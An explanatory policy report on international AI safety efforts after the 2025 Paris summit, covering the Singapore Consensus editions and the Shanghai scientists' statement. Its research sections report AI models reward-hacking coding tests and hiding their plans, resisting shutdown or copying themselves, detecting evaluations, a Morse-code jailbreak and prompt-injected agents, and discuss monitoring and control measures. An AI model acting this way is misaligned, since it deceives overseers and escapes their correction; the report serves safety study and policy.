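# How scientists kept frontier AI risk on the international agenda after the 2025 Paris summit

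## What the Paris declaration left out, and how a change of venue can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of summit diplomacy in November 2023, when the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and each produced a summit text, meaning a declaration or statement for governments to sign. Governments dealt at length with frontier risk at Bletchley and Seoul. Frontier risk means severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, through help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which people can no longer steer, constrain or stop an AI system. The Paris declaration contained almost nothing on the subject. Over the next seven months, scientists raised it elsewhere. They agreed on research priorities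 in Singapore, issued a statement in Shanghai and, during the UN General Assembly in New York, backed a call for governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would prohibit under all circumstances.

### What governments signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to national law. The declaration was not binding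 and set no limits on any system. Both the United States and China supported it, but neither of the next two summits produced a declaration that both countries supported.

Six months later, in Seoul, governments became more specific. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement; the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception" or by copying itself without human approval. Deception here means behaviour that gives people a false picture of what a system is doing, can do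 or aims at. The ministers also planned to identify the levels at which risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was a step towards risk thresholds, which are measurable levels of capability or risk that require a set action, such as halting release. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, the regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported.

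Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made parallel promises on the first day in Seoul. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies, too, were to define their thresholds before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments but said governments would have to supplement them with other regulatory measures. When France took over the summit series, the ministers' thresholds and the companies' frameworks were both unfinished.

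The French government renamed the event the AI Action Summit, co-hosted it with India and changed its purpose. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a meeting built around adoption, investment and inclusion. It had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had capped attendance at 100 people. The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international coordination.

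The declaration covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. In it the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. The text does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, deception or loss of control, and it includes none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris. In a clause that mattered later, the signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations, thereby backing another forum where people could raise frontier risk.

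The official programme had the same gap. Bengio had chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence modelled on the UN climate panel's assessments, which nearly 100 experts had completed just before the summit. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme. He discussed it at side events instead. Caroli found that many of the companies had met their Seoul commitments, but none presented its framework at the summit and several used the stage to show new products. The hosts had set aside no time for anyone to examine the work the companies had done.

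### Who refused to sign, and how scientists reacted

About sixty states, including China, signed the declaration, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A British spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Washington gave no specific reason, as Davies (2025) noted for Euronews in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. But Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. According to Caroli, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the passages on inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

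American pressure may also help explain why frontier risk is missing from the declaration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, recounts a report from *The Times* in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. According to *The Times*, the United States wanted the text to make no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published declaration discusses the environment and the UN but not existential risk. If *The Times* was right, the United States got its way only on the point that mattered most to safety researchers, and it still did not sign.

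Leading scientists were angry, some of them before the summit opened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, called a leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Bengio wrote that, given the science, leaders should take major risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Davies that the declaration was a step backwards for international collaboration. The campaigning organisation he leads, the Future of Life Institute, had urged countries not to sign.

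Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to address weapons, the risks of autonomous systems, and economic disruption. He also wanted it to ensure that democracies stayed ahead of authoritarian countries, an aim that is hard to reconcile with the cooperation between American and Chinese researchers that Tegmark and Bengio would soon promote.

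Some people were disappointed for reasons other than frontier risk. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, complained to Davies that the text did too little to address existing harms. By contrast, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, in *Expert Comment*, called the declaration a welcome shift away from the safety emphasis of the earlier summits. A commentary in Tech Policy Press described the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul as far-fetched, and regretted that Britain and America refused to sign because their signatures would have pushed such risks further aside.

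The thin text may also reflect the number of countries involved. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft together, the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The record of the summits partly supports her point, since 27 countries and the EU agreed on the detailed paragraphs in Seoul, while about twice as many states signed the vague ones in Paris. But Transformer found the final declaration identical to the draft it had leaked the week before, so any bargaining that weakened the text happened before the leak.

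### Why scientists could act where governments would not

Diplomats distinguish official negotiation from Track II dialogue, talks between non-officials of different countries that are meant to inform official diplomacy. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where from 1957 American, Soviet and other scientists discussed nuclear weapons while their governments were adversaries. Participants speak only for themselves, so they can issue a joint statement without any government making a concession, and the organisers can choose a small group that already shares a technical vocabulary. Officials may listen, borrow an idea and deny any connection with the talks. All of this works because the participants have no authority, but the method is weak for the same reason, since no company has to observe a risk threshold that the scientists agree on.

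In early 2025 the governments disagreed mostly about regulation, industrial advantage and the wording of multilateral commitments, and computer scientists in Beijing and Montreal did not need to take sides on those issues. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that Chinese experts had come to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risk. He thought that states on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help build a common understanding. He also noted that China, the United States and Britain share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminal groups, because all three have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any such group does.

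Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that trying to steer the next summit, which India was to host, back to Bletchley's goals "would be a mistake", because it would force frontier risk, economic growth and social harms into one text and dilute all of them. He thought safety and security needed "their own dedicated processes", with a focus narrow enough for Washington to accept. Some European officials told Caroli that they might instead ask for an end to the summits and put their effort into existing commitments, including the planned UN panel. Over the following months, scientists tried two very different venues, a closed meeting of specialists and the UN, with its 193 member states.

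Tegmark explained how research without official backing might still change policy. "The easiest way to get the political will is to do the nerd research," he said in May 2025, in an AFP report published by The Star as *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). His example was nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet after a nuclear war. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the American president Ronald Reagan took the danger seriously without having to live through it. The example supports the claim that research can reach leaders before a disaster happens, but it is a weaker guide to 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear arms since 1969, so the scientists' findings could feed into official talks. The closest equivalent for frontier AI was the summit series, and the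 hosts of its latest meeting had just dropped the subject.

### Venue shift and four tests of success

A venue shift moves an issue from a forum where it is losing to one where it may fare better. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle, 2003), a study of Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad, defines venue shopping as finding "a decision setting that offers the best prospects for reaching one's policy goals". Pralle builds on work that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published in 1993. In their theory, how people see an issue and which institution handles it reinforce each other. A policy can stay fixed for a long time while a friendly institution controls it, then change quickly once opponents find another institution that is open to a different view. The prevailing view at Paris was that AI was an investment opportunity,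 and the guest list suited that view. Frontier risk seems to fit better at a research conference, as a technical problem, or at the UN, as a common danger.

International lawyers use the term "regime shifting" for moving an issue from one treaty system to another. After the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property came into force in 1995, developing countries and campaign groups that disliked its terms took the issue to bodies for public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. They got new treaties in some of these forums, and non-binding declarations or new interpretations of old agreements in others.

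Peter Haas, another political scientist, explained why experts might succeed in such places. He argued that governments turn to "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of causes and effects, when they are uncertain, including about their own interests. By that argument, a government already sure that its interest lay in winning a race had less reason to consult the scientists of 2025.

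American tobacco policy is a case where a change of venue worked. According to Baumgartner's *Policy Competition and Friction*, the old policy lost its protection because health institutions asserted more and more control over the subject, not because the US Department of Agriculture gradually changed its view of the health effects of smoking. Unlike a scientific conference, these institutions could act on what they believed.

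Autonomous weapons, which once activated can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, show that an issue can gain a second venue and still stall. States have discussed them for more than a decade in Geneva, under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons whose expert group works by consensus. Supporters of new rules also took the matter to the UN General Assembly in New York, where resolutions do not require consensus. Bruun and colleagues record three resolutions there between 2023 and 2025, and consultations in May 2025 that 96 states attended. At the end of 2025 there was still no treaty. States disagreed even on whether to begin negotiating one, and most still regarded Geneva as the proper forum. Bruun and colleagues also mention the option of negotiating outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That route produced a treaty, but the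 United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

These cases suggest four tests for the scientists' efforts. The easiest to pass is access to decision makers, meaning that ministers, heads of government or the officials responsible for AI met the scientists or gave them a formal hearing. The effort on autonomous weapons had plenty of access, so access alone cannot count for much. A harder test is whether official texts adopt what the scientists propose. The word "safe" in the Paris declaration committed nobody to anything, so passing this test requires a specific proposal, such as a risk threshold or a prohibition, to appear in a resolution, a summit text or a law. The Seoul ministers' statement is a fair benchmark because 27 countries and the EU had already put deception and the evasion of oversight in writing there. A later text that contains less is a retreat, even if more states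 sign it.

The next test is whether the states and companies that build frontier AI, above all those of the United States and China, make commitments. This needs a separate test because a large majority of countries can agree on a rule while the most heavily armed powers stay outside it, as happened with the mine ban. The hardest test is changed conduct, meaning that a developer has delayed or withheld a model it would otherwise have released, or a government has inspected or stopped one it would otherwise have left alone. The frameworks that many companies published after Seoul count as commitments, and a company would meet the harder test by holding back a finished model because of its framework. Even then, the scientists may not deserve the credit, since an accident, a lawsuit or a commercial worry can have the same effect.

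The three efforts to which these tests apply came within about five months of one another:

- **Late April 2025:** researchers met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research, published on 8 May.
- **July 2025:** Chinese and Western scientists issued the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control.
- **22 September 2025:** the Global Call for AI Red Lines opened with a request that governments agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, as recorded in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*.

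## Agreeing on research first: the Singapore Consensus

The organisers of the Singapore meeting were responding to the failure in Paris. They argued that rivals who cannot agree on rules for AI can still agree on which safety problems need research, and can share much of what they learn. Max Tegmark, who helped plan the meeting, said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", as Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*.

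The argument's first premise is that harm from AI can cross borders, which gives competing states a common interest, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had already noted. "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries," Tegmark said. The second premise is that much safety knowledge does not make a model more capable, so a company loses little by publishing a better test for dangerous behaviour. Tegmark said that the companies that sent people to Singapore wanted to share their safety concerns, and that "they don't have to share their secret sauce".

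A government can support a research priority without accepting any limit on its own industry, and the research may make limits possible later. A risk threshold is useless until someone can measure the risk, and states are unlikely to sign an agreement on AI if they cannot check that the others are keeping it. Tegmark ultimately wanted rules, and he hoped that before the next summit governments would begin to treat AI like biotechnology, where each country has safety standards and new drugs must pass trials.

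Singapore had its own reasons to host. Officials of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates digital media and promotes the technology industry, wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that AI had to be trustworthy to be adopted over the long term. They also wanted to give Southeast Asian countries a common language for research and regulation. The Consensus opens with a similar argument, that trust gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". The hosts in Paris had described AI in much the same way, and this wording may have made it easier for governments interested mainly in growth to support safety research.

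### Who wrote the 2025 text

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), eight scientists formed the planning committee. Five worked in North America, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They prepared a consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

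The committee sent the draft to all the attendees before the meeting. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025, and the organisers published the final version on 8 May, after several rounds of written and spoken comments. A one-day meeting leaves time to correct a draft but hardly to replace it, so the committee's choice of sources probably had a large influence on the result.

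Contributors to the Singapore Consensus included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Staff from the official safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France, and from the EU's AI Office, also took part. They all contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

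Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, including the United States and China, but the list of contributors names no American federal agency and no Chinese ministry. The only American official on it worked for New York City. The list also includes none of the Chinese companies that sell advanced models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chinese scientists took part, but the American government was represented only by the NIST guidelines that the committee used as a source. The text is therefore good evidence that researchers in rival countries could agree, but much weaker evidence that their governments could.

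### Three layers of research

Tegmark and colleagues grouped the problems into risk assessment, development and control. They followed the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which each layer of protection should catch some of what the others miss. They covered only general-purpose AI and technical work that would make it "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

In risk assessment, researchers try to establish how severe and how likely a harm is, and whether a system has crossed a risk threshold. One method is the uplift study, which compares how well people carry out a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without a model's help. The main difficulty is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot yet prove that a model lacks one. One system consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until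 after its release. The Singapore Consensus therefore calls for better ways to draw out rare or suppressed abilities.

The Singapore Consensus also called for a proper science of measurement for AI, because many existing tests measure skill at taking tests or poorly predict what a model will do in use. Companies have a commercial reason to want better measurement too, since a cautious developer has to leave a wide safety margin when measurements are imprecise. For outside inspections, the paper proposed a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator cannot see the model's internal parameters and the developer does not know exactly which tests the evaluator is running. This would protect the developer's trade secrets and prevent it from preparing the model for the test.

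Development covers building the system. Engineers specify how it should behave, check that the specified behavior is what people need, build the system, and then verify that it meets the specification. In diplomacy, "verification" means checking that a party keeps a commitment, and both senses are relevant to the Consensus.

Specification is harder than it sounds, because a system can follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to solve programming problems but looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the model not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. This result is awkward for anyone worried about deception, because training against the visible signs of a fault can remove those signs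 without fixing the fault.

Another part of the development agenda concerns whether people need the riskiest type of system at all. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is very intelligent in one narrow field, and a robotic lawnmower is autonomous, but both are easy to control. A system with all three properties is the hardest to control, so the paper calls for research on systems that lack at least one of them. This is as close as the 2025 text comes to questioning the companies' plans. The leading developers were trying to build more powerful general-purpose agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves.

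Control means monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when it misbehaves. The tools include ordinary ones such as filters, logs and off-switches, but even off-switches need research. The system may run on many machines at once, and if it is driving a car, something else has to take over the driving. A sufficiently capable system might also act to prevent the shutdown.

The deeper problem is how people can oversee a system more capable than they are. One proposal is to have weaker but trusted systems monitor a stronger one; another is to have strong systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can spot the errors. Tegmark and colleagues warned that such methods might not work for superhuman systems. They wanted researchers to combine several safeguards and estimate the probability that the combination would work.

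The contributors disagreed about how dangerous AI was. They repeated the International AI Safety Report's finding that, by broad consensus, current systems could not cause loss of control, while opinions about its likelihood over the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. A disagreement of that size would have been a serious obstacle in a negotiation over rules. It mattered less for a research agenda, because people who disagree about a probability can all want a better estimate of it.

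### What competitors can afford to share

The organisers call the shareable part of this work "areas of mutual interest". Tegmark and colleagues defined these in 2025 as research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely", drawing on a paper by Ben Bucknall and others about where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety. They make a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards because a crash of either company's aircraft can frighten passengers away from flying altogether.

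Incident reporting is the clearest example in AI. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's data after reading a malicious instruction on a web page. If the company has logged what the agent did and reports it to a shared database, competitors can check their own products for the same weakness. The company admits an embarrassing failure but does not reveal how it trains its models.

But the aircraft comparison makes voluntary sharing look easier than it is. An annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to investigate aircraft accidents on their territory, and a crashed airliner is hard to hide. An AI company may be the only party that knows about an incident, and it may expect a lawsuit if it discloses what happened. Aircraft manufacturers cooperated voluntarily on safety in addition to compulsory investigations, but AI had no international requirement for such investigations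 in 2025.

Some safety knowledge is also much easier to share than the rest. In the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) point out that nobody loses an advantage by sharing a filter that keeps weapons instructions and images of child abuse out of training data. A company or country might likewise warn others that a new system could help criminals. But Tegmark and colleagues thought that methods for bringing out a model's more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to publish. Casper and Mindermann also caution that developers could use research on overseeing very capable systems to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that provides no net gain in safety.

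The second edition also defines areas of mutual interest more modestly, as research and information on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks". This is easier to defend than the 2025 wording, but a company with little to lose from sharing still needs a reason to make the effort.

### The 2026 edition

Scientists met in Singapore again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition appeared in July. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the organisers wanted to take account of more capable models, the expected spread of agents, and growing misuse for scams, cyberattacks and sexual images. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part.

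The most important change in the list of contributors was the addition of staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, along with two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were represented again. The steering committee had grown to 14 members and included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The list still included no American federal agency.

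#### Preparing for failures

The 2025 text had covered society's resilience to AI in one paragraph at the end of the part on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a fourth layer of defence, because a year of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. New models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Models that anyone could download were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users could remove the safeguards from the downloadable models, and nobody could recall these models after their release.

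Research in the new layer starts from the assumption that some attacks and accidents will happen. For cyberattacks, it includes AI tools that favour defenders and faster ways to repair flaws in power grids and other critical infrastructure. For biological weapons, it includes worldwide screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder for someone with a dangerous recipe to get the material. Other work covers shared incident reports, recovery after disruptions, and ways to identify AI agents online.

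This change has a political advantage because a government can prepare hospitals and software suppliers for an attack without restraining any AI company. But governments could also use it as an excuse not to restrain AI companies at all. Casper and Mindermann present resilience as a complement to prevention, not a replacement. That distinction matters greatly for loss of control, which they define as leaving no clear path back to human control.

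#### Loss of control and red lines

In 2025 the contributors stressed how much experts disagreed about loss of control. The 2026 edition keeps the judgement that current systems are not capable of causing it, but the language around that judgement is sharper. Casper and Mindermann describe experiments on systems that copied themselves or resisted being shut down, and treat these as evidence about separate abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. They also mention agents that earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. They write that some scientists now have "credible fears" that AI systems might soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

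The problem became harder to study, partly because some models could now tell when they were being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it might be under evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The double-blind inspections proposed in 2025 would not solve this, because they prevent the developer, but not the model, from recognising the test.

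Developers had also begun to use AI to supervise AI development. Casper and Mindermann worry that staff will no longer understand how their own company's safety checks work. They also worry that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could move too fast for society to manage. They ask for basic measurements, such as how research effort is divided between people and machines, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work.

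Red lines also became more prominent. Tegmark and colleagues had mentioned 'technical "red lines" or risk thresholds' in a list of future work on audits. The second edition names "clear, operationalizable red lines" as a priority for loss of control and for runaway self-improvement. In both editions, though, the term means something close to a risk threshold. Neither edition proposes a general prohibition or fixes the point at which a developer would have to stop. The contributors asked researchers to find out where red lines could be set and left the decision to others.

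#### A summary for officials and ten principles for agents

A new summary sorts the research into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control. Each entry explains what is at stake and lists the most urgent research. The entry on biological and chemical security, for example, lists uplift studies, thresholds for unacceptable risk, filters for training data and the screening of DNA orders. Casper and Mindermann wrote the summary to inform research funding, standards and international coordination, though they say the Consensus is "not a policy document". Officials could use it to write a call for research proposals without having to read a survey of machine-learning problems.

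The longest addition is a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It covers current practice as well as research, and draws on developers' documentation and on laws, standards and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Its ten principles run from an agent's design to its daily use.

| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give the agent only the access that its current task needs |
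| Design and development | Traceable identity | Identify each agent and record on whose authority it acts |
| Design and development | Auditability | Keep logs of its actions that nobody can secretly alter |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Test its abilities and failures, then release it in phases |
| Testing and deployment | Adversarial resilience | Attack the agent, its tools and its software supply chain in tests |
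| Testing and deployment | Multi-agent stability | Work out how errors could spread and grow among agents |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Compare its behaviour with a baseline and contain deviations |
| Operation and monitoring | Interruptibility | Maintain an off-switch that the agent cannot disable |
| Operation and monitoring | Legibility | Make its reasoning and decisions open to inspection |
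| Operation and monitoring | Human oversight | Require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

The companion report turns the principle of least privilege, for example, into tasks for particular companies. The developer of an agent limits its permissions to the current task and builds in a check before each use of a tool. The business that deploys the agent decides which further actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider supplies an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. An agent hijacked through a malicious email can then do only limited damage.

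An engineer could follow these recommendations, unlike most of the 2025 text. They are also the closest to what companies already wanted help with, because doubts about reliability and security were holding back sales of agents. The companion report treats frontier risk more narrowly. It covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and expressly excludes agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, a case central to the fear of loss of control. It also still lists self-improving agents as an open problem.

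### Whether agreement on research was enough

The main objection is that the contributors agreed because their agreement had no consequences. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and neither is binding. If companies neglect safety because they are racing each other, a better list of research problems does not change their incentives.

The second edition contains good evidence for this objection, even though its purpose is to set priorities for science. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. They add that a lack of scientific progress may not be "even the main bottleneck" in managing risk.

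The organisers reply that they never meant research to replace rules. Tegmark and colleagues had already called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" in 2025. A year later the contributors went further and asked policymakers for help, above all for requirements that would make frontier developers more transparent and give researchers evidence to study. They also wrote that it was in no nation's interest to frame AI progress as a race between great powers, which is a political judgement regardless of the document's official scope.

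Which side is right depends on the problem. For sexual deepfakes of children, Casper and Mindermann describe the science as comparatively mature and say the obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Further agreement on research priorities does little to help there. Other problems still need research. A law could require every developer to test for deception before release, but the test would prove little if the model could detect it and behaved well only while being tested. Researchers also have no reliable way yet to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a downloadable model so that nobody can restore it with further training. Most frontier risks resemble these last two examples more than the first, which favours the organisers.

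The expected timing of the risks supports the critics' case. The 2026 contributors thought that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years", and that new hacking abilities could cause disruption within months. A research programme often needs longer than that to produce a method, and companies need longer still to adopt it. If the science will arrive too late, governments have to act on imperfect measurements, for instance by setting a cautious threshold and revising it later. The Consensus lists what to measure but gives no guidance on what governments should do in the meantime if the measurements are poor.

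Leaving policy out allowed employees of competing companies and scientists from rival countries to put their names to one document. It also meant that a company could send a researcher to Singapore and welcome the result without changing its own practices. Both effects are usual in Track II dialogue.

One aim was to "spur international research collaboration", according to the organisers' introduction, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some joint work of this kind followed. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic tasks, in settings such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. They found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data along the way, so checking only the final answer is not enough. Participants from 14 countries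 in the Asia-Pacific region also tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages, and found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

Singapore AISI's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists these exercises beside the new edition but does not attribute them to the Consensus. Singapore had already organised a similar regional challenge, with participants from China, India, Japan and several Southeast Asian countries, as the IMDA officials recount in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Its testing programme might well have continued without the Consensus. The exercises also concerned data leaks, a practical worry for businesses, and did not test for loss of control or whether AI systems would help with weapons.

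The companion report drew on standards work more than it can be shown to have influenced it. It takes its stages from international standards and compares its principles with draft Chinese standards for agents, the EU's AI Act and an American initiative on agent standards. Its contributors hoped that identifying common ground would help countries recognise one another's safety checks. They called their findings exploratory and noted that developers and governments agreed less about agents than about more established AI risks.

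Casper and Mindermann hope the Consensus will "inform research funding". The companion report cites a June 2026 announcement by Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders about research on the safety of many interacting agents. Both editions list this subject as a priority, but the report does not present the announcement as a result of the Singapore meetings. Neither edition assigns a budget, deadline or responsible institution to any of the problems it describes.

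## Joint demands from Chinese and Western scientists: the Shanghai statement

The Singapore Consensus left it to others to decide when an AI developer must stop. In July 2025 a smaller group of scientists, about half of them working in China, took up that question in Shanghai. They wanted governments to require evidence of safety from developers, and to agree on prohibitions that other countries could check. Five members of the Singapore planning committee, including Bengio, Tegmark and Russell, also signed the Shanghai statement.

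### The earlier dialogues

The Shanghai meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series that Bengio and Russell founded in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk set up, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Most participants are computer scientists or specialists in AI policy. Company executives, staff of public bodies and former politicians have also attended, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

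The first group met near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports that more than 20 experts took part and that some signed a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Venice that September, they signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which urged states to cooperate on safety even while they competed over capabilities.

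### What the signatories asked for

The Safe AI Forum hosted the fourth dialogue with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened there the next day. Bengio took part remotely, according to *"AI Godfather" Hinton, Andrew Yao and Other Scientists* (Gu, 2025), a Chinese-language article on the news site Huanqiu. The participants' statement, also known as the Shanghai Consensus, is about human control and alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals people intend.

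The signatories began by stating that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability means that a system can do something, and propensity means that it tends to do it. A model might be able to mislead its developer but never do so, or might try and fail. By claiming that some systems have both, the signatories went further than the statements from earlier dialogues, which had mostly placed the danger in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out. Concordia AI is a Chinese safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, was among the signatories.

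Loss of control remained a prediction, though the signatories saw growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Gu reasons that AI is approaching human intelligence and may surpass it, and that existing systems have already deceived their developers, so a more intelligent system might escape human control or fall into criminal hands, with catastrophic results. Gu's argument is compatible with the judgement in the Singapore Consensus that current systems could not cause loss of control, but it extrapolates a long way, from a system that misleads a tester for an hour to one that nobody can stop.

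The Shanghai statement made three demands, and the one addressed to developers was for safety assurance. It called on governments to require developers to carry out rigorous evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and to monitor advanced models before and after deployment. Companies had promised some of this in Seoul, but only voluntarily.

The signatories wanted governments to set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for the actions of AI systems, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The ban proposed in Beijing had instead covered the development of systems with certain abilities. Concordia AI describes the Shanghai red lines as "behavioral". One possible reason for the change is that a ban on any system able to deceive its creators would have been hard to defend by July 2025, when the signatories believed that such systems already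 existed.

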